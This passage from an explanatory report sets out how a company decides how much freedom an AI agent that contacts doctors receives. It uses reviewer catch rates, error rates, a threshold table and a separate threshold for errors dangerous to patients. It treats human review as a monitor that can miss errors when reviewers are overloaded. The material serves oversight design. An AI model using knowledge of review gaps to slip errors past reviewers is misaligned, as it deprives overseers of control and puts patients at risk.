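In November 2026 the OCC, which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for its examiners suggesting that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure grow, and that the system's technical sophistication matters less (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, an agent that sends basic emails to doctors needs closer control than one that writes excellent summaries for the brand team.

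The main reason to give an agent more freedom is a low error rate. A high catch rate among reviewers is not enough on its own. If 1% of 15,000 weekly contacts are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, ending the review would release another 120 errors a week. If only 0.1% are wrong, it would release another 12. The catch rate matters because it shows whether reviewers can measure the agent's error rate. If they miss half the errors, finding none in a sample of 3,000 contacts is weak evidence that the agent makes few.

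The company should write down its thresholds before it sees any results and apply them to one kind of decision at a time.

| Result | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A large random sample shows very few errors, and reviewers have proved that they can recognise them | Loosen approval by one step, for example from each batch to rules |
| The interval for the catch rate includes the required level | Change nothing and keep testing |
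| The whole interval is below the required level | Stop counting on the review; reduce what the agent may do until a new test goes better |
| A dangerous error reaches a doctor | Stop that kind of contact until someone finds and removes the cause |
| The agent gets a new model, tool or source of data | Return to a tighter form of approval until reviewers have tested the change |

Errors that could harm a patient need their own threshold, because a good average can hide them. Even if reviewers catch all 20 dangerous errors in a test, they could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors. The company should therefore keep a person involved in these decisions even after a good test result.

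When reviewers do badly, it is usually better to let the agent contact fewer doctors, choose from fewer messages or use fewer sources of data, so that there are fewer errors to miss. The natural reaction is to make reviewers approve more of the agent's actions, but this adds to the workload that may have caused the problem.
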